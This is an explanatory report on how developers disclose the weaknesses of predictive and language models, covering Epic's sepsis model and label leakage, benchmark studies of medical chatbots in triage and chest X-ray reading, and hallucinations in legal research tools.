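The disagreement about the definition of sepsis is harder to settle. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, the diagnosis codes a hospital uses to charge for a stay, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria such as signs of organ damage. One of them told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone are imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Epic also had a point when it later told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that sepsis has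 no universally accepted definition. Other tests that used diagnosis codes gave better results than Michigan's. One of these, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), found an AUC of 0.73 at five Colorado hospitals.

But a diagnosis code doesn't record the hour sepsis began. A test based on codes alone can count a high score as a success even if it came after the patient developed sepsis or after a doctor noticed it.

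### Predicting what the doctor already suspects

A doctor who suspects sepsis usually orders blood cultures to look for bacteria, a test of lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients), antibiotics and sometimes fluids. These orders go into the patient's record, which supplies the model's inputs. If an antibiotic order has a positive weight in the formula, the score rises as soon as the doctor places the order. The higher score is then correct, but it gives the doctor no new information.

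Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the correct answer reaches the model through its inputs. The chest drains described earlier caused a similar problem, since they too are a trace of care the patient has already received. With early sepsis, however, a patient can leave the blind spot within minutes when a doctor orders a culture, even if her condition hasn't changed.

An early sign of this came from Colorado, where Bennett and colleagues, who included an Epic employee, found that the model predicted sepsis better than the hospitals' existing warning score, which had an AUC of 0.62. But the model's score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test. Some of that delay may have been because the model didn't run in the emergency departments. Still, anyone who read the paper in 2019 could have asked how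 often doctors already suspected sepsis when the alert fired.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the problem directly in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, including 3,766 with sepsis. For each stay, they took the patient's highest score before a cutoff time, then repeated this with earlier cutoffs.

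| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order for cultures, lactate, antibiotics or fluids | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The good whole-stay figures include scores from after patients had developed sepsis. The model did no better than chance on scores from before anyone had ordered a test or treatment. About 5% of its alerts were correct, roughly the same as the 4.9% of all stays that involved sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria.

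Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Less information is available early in a stay. The record held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the time of the first sepsis-related order, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So more than half of the drop might have happened to any model, because early sepsis is hard to predict. The rest is consistent with Epic's model relying on doctors' suspicions.

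The AUC also varied with the type of order. It was 0.61 for scores from before the first fluids but 0.53 for scores from before the first blood culture, which doctors may order when they strongly suspect sepsis.

An order is an imperfect sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, and the study covers one medical centre. It also doesn't show that a late alert is useless, since a doctor who suspects sepsis may still be slow to treat it. Epic (2021) cited an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. A hospital could reasonably use the model to speed up treatment, but that is a different purpose from finding patients everyone has missed.

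### What the briefs contained

While the Michigan researchers were testing the sepsis model, Lu and colleagues at Stanford were checking the documentation. They collected 15 published guidelines on what developers should report about a predictive model, including the one for model cards. They merged duplicate items and were left with 220. Four reviewers then read the briefs for 12 of Epic's most widely used models and checked which items each brief included.

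The median brief reported 39% of the items that applied to it, with a range of 31% to 47%. The sepsis brief was about average, reporting 68 of 169 items. All 12 briefs stated the model's inputs, output and intended use, but they gave much less information about how far a hospital could trust the results.

| Item | Briefs that reported it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| List of inputs | 12 |
| How to use the model in clinical care | 12 |
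| Positive predictive value | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 5 |
| External validation | 4 |
| Performance by subgroup | 4 |
| Amount of missing data | 1 |
| Warning on when to stop using the model | 1 |
| Margin of error for the performance figures | 0 |
| Analysis of the model's errors | 0 |

If anything, these counts are generous, because the reviewers gave credit when they were unsure and accepted an invitation to contact Epic's support staff as describing how to test the model in a new setting. But a low percentage doesn't by itself prove the documentation was poor. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that 220 items would burden developers and overwhelm readers, and that some items matter much more than others. They also looked at only one company, so the study can't show whether Epic's documentation was worse than its competitors'.

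In Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021), Nigam Shah, one of the researchers, blamed the use of "useless models, such as the one about sepsis" on poor guidance about how to report such information. Better reporting would have helped, because a hospital that saw an external validation with an AUC of 0.63 would have had a reason to hesitate. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A cancer hospital couldn't tell from a single AUC, measured at three unnamed health systems, that the model might do worse there.

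But a developer could have completed most of the checklist without revealing the main problem. None of the 12 most commonly requested items concerns whether the model works before a doctor suspects the disease. The briefs did well on the two closest items. Eleven of the 12 briefs made clear whether the inputs would be available when the hospital used the model, and in all 12, the inputs were not part of the outcome. An antibiotic order can pass both checks because it is in the record when the model runs and isn't itself a diagnosis of sepsis, but neither check covers why the doctor ordered the antibiotic.

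In response to the Stanford study, and after discussions with the researchers, Epic expanded its briefs to include margins of error, its method for handling missing data and more detail about the algorithms.

### The revised model

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. It released that version in 2022. The new model combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. It reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and recommended that each hospital train the model on its own data before using it, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

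By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, but more than 100 organisations still used the original, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained the new model on local data. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new model did better at every site. The table shows the new model's results, with the positive predictive value at the threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

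| Health system | AUC before sepsis criteria | AUC also before clinicians acted | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

The AUC hardly falls when the researchers count only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. This is strong evidence that Epic repaired much of the original problem. An earlier test by Currey and Tarabichi, published in 2025, also found a large improvement in one emergency department, where the new model had an AUC of 0.90 and the old one 0.77.

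Local testing remains important because the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. Most alerts were still false. For every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts, unless the hospital silenced repeats.

One weakness of this study is that doctors could see the alerts. An alert may have prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help determine whether a patient counts as having sepsis under Sepsis-3, so the model could have helped make its own predictions come true. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because the hospitals recorded about as much sepsis as before and had already been using alerts from the old version.

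In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the new model silently at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for a definition based on a federal quality measure, and 0.85 for one that public health officials use for surveillance. Epic was therefore right that the definition of sepsis makes a substantial difference.

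For Sepsis-3, the AUC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate test. They nevertheless conclude that the model's performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. The lactate result does not fit well with that conclusion, though it may not be a sign of leakage. Another measure, which reflects how many alerts are correct, rose at the same time, so the comparison may have involved sicker patients, who are harder to rank.

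The overall AUC of 0.89 is also partly due to easy cases. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75. For individual predictions covering the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, so a hospital that wants the alert for its intensive care unit should not expect an AUC of 0.89.

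Both studies share a limitation that comparing scores cannot remove. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection, which researchers identify from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If nobody suspects an infection, the patient doesn't count as a sepsis case, so an alert for that patient isn't counted as correct and a missed alert isn't counted as an error. The definition may also place the onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians who read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the typical correct alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site, so the model can give useful warning. But an alert three hours before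 the Sepsis-3 onset may still be later than many doctors would want.

### What a hospital would have needed to know

A careful reader of the original brief could have seen medication orders among the inputs and suspected leakage, but could not have worked out how much it mattered. Epic's promise of transparency might suggest full access to the model's weights, but even that would not have been enough, because the effect also depends on when doctors place their orders.

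The brief would have had to state how Epic decided that a patient had sepsis and when it had begun. Alongside the usual AUC, it would have had to report the model's performance before the first sepsis-related order and the typical time between that order and the alert. With the Michigan figures, the warning could have been short: "Before staff order tests or treatment for sepsis, this score does not distinguish patients who will develop it from those who will not. At a threshold of 6, it flags one in five cases by that point." A hospital that read this might still have bought the model to speed up treatment, but would have had no reason to rely on it to find patients staff had overlooked.

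Epic could have written such a warning without a clinical trial. Kamran and colleagues needed only the model's past scores and the time of each order, which health records normally include. A hospital can do the same calculation on its own records if it first runs the model silently for a few months.

The new version comes with a warning of roughly this kind. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a patient's evaluation if no blood count is available yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues followed that advice, so the AUCs in the table leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Because the warning describes a specific situation, a hospital can count how many of its patients it affects, and either speed up its blood tests or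 have a nurse check those patients without waiting for a score.

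## General-purpose language models in medicine

The sepsis model performs one task, so Epic could have described its main weakness in two sentences. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, responds to any request from a patient, a doctor or other software. Its blind spots are therefore much harder to list, even when its average performance is very high.

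### How well the best systems do

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. The system has an AI model act as a panel of clinical experts. Lapid (2026) reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* that it first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests, revises its working diagnosis based on the results, and orders more tests if needed.

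Microsoft's AI diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital could call in specialists. The cases were also simulations, and a study with real patients at a Boston hospital is still to come. But the system's lead over the physicians is large, and it had to gather its own information. Earlier tests mostly used multiple-choice questions. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told Lapid that such tests are unrealistic because "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Language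 models already do extremely well on them. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical examination.

An 83% success rate still leaves about 52 of the 304 complex cases without the right diagnosis. A hospital would want to know what those 52 had in common, if anything.

### Why the gaps are hard to list

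The chest X-ray collection CXR14 has labels for 14 conditions, so a developer can at least report results for each. A language model has no such list, and some of its failures fall in categories that hardly anyone would think to test.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 16 versions of a message from a 27-year-old who reported thoughts of an overdose. A banner with a link to a crisis line appeared every time. When the researchers added normal blood test results to the message, the banner never appeared. Someone listing blind spots in advance would be unlikely to include "suicidal patients who mention normal blood tests", even though the category is clear once it has been found.

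The way a question is asked also matters. The formal definition of a blind spot assumes a fixed model *f*, but for a language model, *f* in effect includes the instructions, the phrasing and the requested form of answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on 2,576 medical exam questions, with and without the answer options. Removing the options lowered accuracy by an average of 31.3 percentage points, and by at least about 24 points for every model. A model may therefore do well on a category of questions in a multiple-choice test but poorly when a doctor types an open question in that category.

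Finally, *f* changes every few months. Researchers tested GPT-5.4 in March and April 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 in July, and GPT-5.6 in a study from September.

### Levels of urgency

The best-known test of whether these models can make a medical distinction concerns triage, the decision about how soon a patient needs care. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and history and another with measurements such as laboratory results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. They gave ChatGPT Health the resulting 960 prompts and asked it to choose one of four levels of urgency for each.

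Three physicians had decided the correct level beforehand. They accepted only one answer in half of the cases, and ChatGPT Health was right in about 66% of those.

| Correct advice | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

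In 33 of the 64 emergency responses (52%), the advice was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Giving advice that is less urgent than it should be is a mistake called under-triage.

The 64 responses came from only four case descriptions, which covered asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health never under-triaged in a further 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and a torn aorta. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it identifies classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how the illness is developing. In one asthma case, its response mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, an early sign of trouble breathing, but played this down because he could still speak in full sentences. The explanation is plausible, but two conditions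 are too few to establish it.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the test caused many of the errors. The original prompt required a single-letter answer from A to D and did not allow clarifying questions. They gave the same cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the wording and the answer format. They could not retest ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region. The table shows the results for the four emergency descriptions.

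| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original rules | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 20.8% |

Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage recommended same-day care. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, a typical answer advised the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded the answers and had to give each one a letter. They often gave this answer a C, the level for care within 24 to 48 hours, because no letter stood for same-day care. A physician who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe.

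Free text can also make models look better. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with a different description of an asthma attack, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in none of the 25 runs with a letter and in all 25 with free text. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The effect of the format depends on the model and the case, so a company can't correct for it with a simple rule.

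The description in which the asthma patient reported only symptoms caused problems in every format. The six models together chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt and in 3 of 30 runs across the other formats. This could be a blind spot that several developers' models share. But the reviewing physician didn't agree that the emergency department was the only acceptable answer for this patient, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay. A developer can hardly admit to an error when doctors disagree about whether it is one, but it could still disclose that the model tends to recommend same-day care in such cases and let each clinic decide whether that is acceptable.

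The 52% figure is too unreliable to support a warning about ChatGPT Health, let alone about language models in general. Under-triage is probably a real problem, though, because later models also under-triaged in a test with many more emergencies. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems, 50 of which described emergencies, in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. The chatbots answered freely, and two respiratory physicians judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

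| Chatbot | Acceptable answers, all 150 questions | Under-triage, 50 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74.0% | 22% |

The 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 is 4 cases out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. The gap between 8% and 52% doesn't show how much OpenAI's models improved, because the questions and the scoring were different.

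A chatbot's stated confidence does little to identify its dangerous answers. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to rate its confidence as it triaged 112 written cases. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies 23 times and reported high confidence each time, but they also reported high confidence in 95.6% of all answers that included a rating. A clinic that sent only low-confidence answers to a nurse would have missed all 23 errors.

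### Negated findings and missing answers

Radiology reports mostly state what is and isn't there, so confusing "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) with "no consolidation" reverses the meaning. *CXR-ContraBench* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that read both images and text make this mistake. The researchers showed each model chest X-rays and asked which finding was present. The options were the correct finding, the same finding with "no" in front of it, and a different finding.

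| Model | Correct, out of 235 | Chose the negated finding |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 74 | 153 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71 | 153 |
| MedGemma-27B | 122 | 105 |
| GPT-4o | 147 | 25 |

Guessing among three options would give about 78 correct answers. The two smaller models at the top of the table did slightly worse than that, and almost all their mistakes were reversals. MedGemma, Google's family of medical models, had this problem too, so medical training doesn't prevent it. The models could often tell findings apart when all the options were positive, which suggests that the word "no" caused much of the trouble. Most of GPT-4o's 88 mistakes, however, had nothing to do with negation.

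Fang and colleagues also propose a simple program to fix this. If the question asks what is present and the model picks "no consolidation", the program changes the answer to "consolidation". This raised MedGemma-4B's score from 31% to 97%. But the only negated option in each question was about the finding that was present, so a model that always picked the negated option, without using the X-ray, would score 100% after the correction. The high score doesn't show that the model can detect the finding. The program would also be little help with an ordinary written report, where "no consolidation" is often true.

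The strongest general-purpose model in this test was GPT-4o, released in 2024. Newer models appear to handle negation in text much better. In *Not What You Meant* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no errors on logic puzzles that depend on the precise meaning of "not", when the prompt stated which meaning to use. Those puzzles contain no images, so a company that wants a new model to read X-rays would still have to repeat the test by Fang and colleagues, which takes little effort because their code is public.

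Language models can also fail when none of the answers offered is right. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether near-perfect exam scores come from reasoning or from recognising familiar patterns. A model that has only learned to pick the most familiar option will pick one even if all of them are wrong. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) altered exam questions so that the right response was to decline to choose. Accuracy dropped substantially for every model except Med-Phi, which improved on the Polish exams but not the English ones.

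Medical software often asks a model to choose from a fixed list, such as a menu of diagnosis codes or a set of six clinics. If no option fits the patient, the model may choose one anyway, and the result will look like any other entry. A company can add a "none of these" option, but it needs to test whether the model uses it.

### Chest X-rays and the cut-off problem

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) compared three commercial models at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (pulmonary edema) and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). It used 1,500 X-rays for each condition, half of them positive, with equal numbers of men and women. The models had to answer "present" or "absent" and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

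GPT-5.4 had the highest AUC for all three conditions, between 0.84 and 0.88, but its answers for pulmonary edema were almost useless. A hospital that compared the models by AUC alone would have chosen it.

| Model | Sensitivity for pulmonary edema | Specificity for pulmonary edema |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3% | at least 97.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.6% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3% | 24.1% |

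GPT-5.4 missed about 718 of the 750 patients with edema. Its AUC could still be high because Haupt and colleagues calculated it from the confidence ratings. They converted "present" with confidence *c* into a probability of c/100, and "absent" into 1 − c/100. An "absent" with 60% confidence became 0.40, and one with 95% confidence became 0.05. GPT-5.4 answered "absent" for nearly everyone, but its confidence tended to be lower when the patient did have edema.

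Whether GPT-5.4 has a blind spot for edema therefore depends on the measure. Its sensitivity was ten times higher for pleural effusion than for edema, at 42.4%, but its AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.88 compared with 0.84. The distinction matters because a company can fix a bad cut-off itself. It could ignore the word "absent" and flag every patient with a confidence rating above, say, 0.20. It would need labelled X-rays from its own hospitals to choose that number, and would have to choose again for the next model. A different cut-off would not have fixed the first sepsis model, because its scores were no better than chance before doctors acted.

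Gemini has the opposite problem of raising too many false alarms. If one in ten patients had edema and the model otherwise performed as it did here, only about 12% of the patients it flagged would have it.

The differences between men and women were mostly small. The clearest was in Gemini's specificity for an enlarged heart, which was 49.3% in men and 40.5% in women, so healthy women would get more false alarms than healthy men. A report that gave only the AUC for each sex would have shown a gap of 0.03 for Gemini and omitted the 718 missed patients.

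All three models have since had successors, and the only way to tell whether the newer models have better cut-offs is to run them on labelled X-rays. A dedicated program may be a better choice than a general-purpose model. Haupt and colleagues mention an older chest X-ray classifier with an AUC of 0.92 for edema, though it was tested on different images.

### What a company can learn from the developer

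A company that builds a symptom checker or an X-ray tool on someone else's model depends on the developer for information about the model's weaknesses. The company's own customers rely on the company for the same information.

Ramaswamy and colleagues quote OpenAI's public statement that ChatGPT Health is meant, among other things, to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". They also mention HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, which covers emergency referrals, and a post in which OpenAI acknowledged that conversations about mental health need particular care. A company can learn from these that OpenAI tests for emergencies and regards mental health as sensitive. But it could not learn from a benchmark score or a general caution that an asthma attack may get a slower referral than a stroke, or that normal blood results can make a crisis banner disappear.

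Developers also publish system cards, which report a new model's test results and risks. Even a system card with detailed medical results could only describe the model as the developer tested it. A company that builds a product on the model adds its own instructions, screens and answer formats, and these can matter as much as the choice of model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues put a long instruction before each patient's message, telling the model to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious the condition was and how soon the patient needed care. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90% accuracy on the 60 triage cases with this instruction, compared with 74% to 87% in the four formats without it. Giving Claude Opus extra time to reason seemed to lower its accuracy, from 86.7% to 81.7%. Both results come from a single run and may not replicate, but they suggest that a company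 can create or remove a weakness without changing the model.

Information about a model also goes out of date quickly. Haupt and colleagues published their results for GPT-5.4 in July 2026, when Xiao and colleagues were already testing ChatGPT-5.5. Xiao and colleagues' study appeared in November, after *Not What You Meant* had used GPT-5.6. Epic's sepsis brief went years without an update, but hospitals were still using the model it described. A careful independent study of a language model may describe a version that its readers no longer use.

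A version name doesn't fully identify the system behind it. Xiao and colleagues used the chatbots' public websites, which showed them only the name. They point out that the exact model, its hidden instructions and its safety settings can change without users noticing. Answers vary even over a few days. In a second round of the same questions, ChatGPT-5.5 gave a clinically consistent answer 94.0% of the time and Grok 4.1 only 84.7%. A company that pays for direct access can usually specify a version, which gives it more control than a hospital whose staff use the website.

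The practical answer is for the company to keep its own test cases and rerun them whenever the model, the instructions or the answer format changes. It needs many different cases, and asking one question many times doesn't replace them, as the four emergency descriptions in the ChatGPT Health study show. Even if a model handles 60 different emergencies without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in under-triage from 8% to 4% between two versions, a company would need about 550 emergencies for each version, or somewhat fewer if both versions answer the same ones. Few companies have that many, but a developer that serves thousands of companies could build such a test once for all of them.

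A useful system card entry would give the version, date, instructions, answer format and result. For the asthma case, it might read: "With this prompt and a one-letter answer, when patients described a severe asthma attack without giving measurements, the model sent them to the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs." A company could repeat that test on its own product in an afternoon. The EU now requires developers of general-purpose models to inform the companies that build on them, but its requirements for describing limitations are much less specific than this.

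## Legal research tools and the distinctions they miss

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Both now sell tools that combine a general-purpose language model with their own legal databases. A lawyer types a question and gets a written answer with links to sources. The links usually lead to real documents, but the answer may misstate their contents or rely on a document that doesn't apply.

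### Four distinctions

A court's holding is the point of law it decided in order to resolve the case. The rest of the opinion may include the facts, each side's arguments, the rulings of lower courts and remarks that weren't needed for the result. Only the holding is binding, and mainly on the courts below. Federal trial courts in Kentucky, for example, must follow a holding of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. In California the same holding is only persuasive, so a judge may disagree with it. A decision stops being good law on a point once a court with the power to do so reverses or overrules it on that point. Legal rules may also differ from state to state.

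*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an answer is reliable only if the source it cites exists and supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and court at the relevant date.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, published examples of commercial tools getting each of these distinctions wrong.

| Distinction | The tool's answer | The error |
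|---|---|---|
| Holding or argument | A court recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the game Second Life (Westlaw) | The court was describing an announcement by the defendant |
| Binding or persuasive | The Eleventh Circuit has no settled standard for retaliation claims under the family leave law (Lexis+ AI) | A recent appeals decision controls, and the conflicting cases are older rulings by lower courts |
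| Good law or overruled | The "undue burden" test applies to state abortion laws (Ask Practical Law AI) | The Supreme Court overturned that test in 2022, as all three cited articles discuss |
| One jurisdiction or another | The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed a US Supreme Court decision (Westlaw) | A state court can't do that on federal law, and the Nebraska court never cited the case |

### The Stanford test

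Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test. Of these, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

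An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 18% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. About 47% of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it left so many questions without a complete answer. Westlaw's answers were the longest, at 350 words on average, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

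The questions were deliberately difficult, so a firm can't use these figures to estimate how often an ordinary query will go wrong. The grading also required judgement. When another grader independently checked 48 answers, the two graders agreed on 85% of them.

Hallucinations were only slightly more common on questions that depended on jurisdiction or date than on the others. A warning to "take care with questions about recent changes in the law" would therefore have missed most of the problem. The products differed more clearly in the causes of their hallucinations, and a single hallucination could have more than one cause.

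| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used a source that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoned wrongly from the sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A source doesn't apply if it comes from the wrong jurisdiction or court, concerns the wrong statute, or is no longer good law. Westlaw often found helpful documents but drew wrong conclusions from them, so its users most needed to read the cited passages. Users of Lexis+ AI also had to consider whether a better source existed.

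These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a tool fails when an overruled case is relevant. The test by Demir and Canbaz described earlier measured such a rate, but for language models used directly, not these products.

### One error, step by step

In Arturo D., a California court upheld a police search of a car without a warrant after the driver failed to produce the required documents. A later decision, People v. Lopez, overturned that rule. Lexis+ AI nevertheless answered that a limited search is reasonable in this situation. It described Arturo D. as good law and cited Lopez in support.

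The tool had found Lopez, the case a lawyer would need. But a court that overturns a rule normally has to explain that rule first, so Lopez probably contains a clear statement of the rule it rejects. The tool appears to have used the old rule and missed that the court had rejected it.

To catch the mistake, a lawyer would have had to open Lopez and read what the court decided. Confirming that the citation was real and that Lopez was still good law would not have been enough, because the problem was with Arturo D. In a similar error about abortion law, the case that Lexis+ AI cited was even marked with a symbol indicating that later courts had treated it positively.

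### Why real documents are not enough

These tools use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database for documents related to the question, then gives them to the language model along with the question. The model no longer has to recall a case from memory, so it is less likely to invent one.

Most search systems choose documents at least partly by how similar their text is to the question. An opinion's text doesn't fully show its authority, since a 1990 opinion reads the same after another court overrules it. The model also receives holdings, arguments and outdated rules together, often in similar language, and has to tell them apart.

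Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who doesn't exist. The tool returned a real opinion by another judge, probably because one of the parties was named William Luther.

Adding information about a case's status can cause a different problem. Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law. The researchers never saw its AI tool cite a flagged case, but they did see it state rules from such cases without any citation. They suspect that the tool writes the answer first and adds citations afterwards, leaving out flagged cases. If so, the claims most likely to be wrong are the hardest to check, because they have no citations.

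### What the companies said

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". Whether such claims are true depends on how "hallucination" is defined. If only an invented case counts, the error about Arturo D. wasn't a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues point out that, on the narrowest definition, a tool could link to Brown v. Board of Education in answer to every question and still be hallucination-free.

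The first version of the study left out Westlaw's main AI tool and tested a more limited product, Ask Practical Law AI. According to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024), critics objected that this product draws only on how-to guides, templates and practical articles. The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to the main tool. The company granted access soon after the study came out, and the main tool hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

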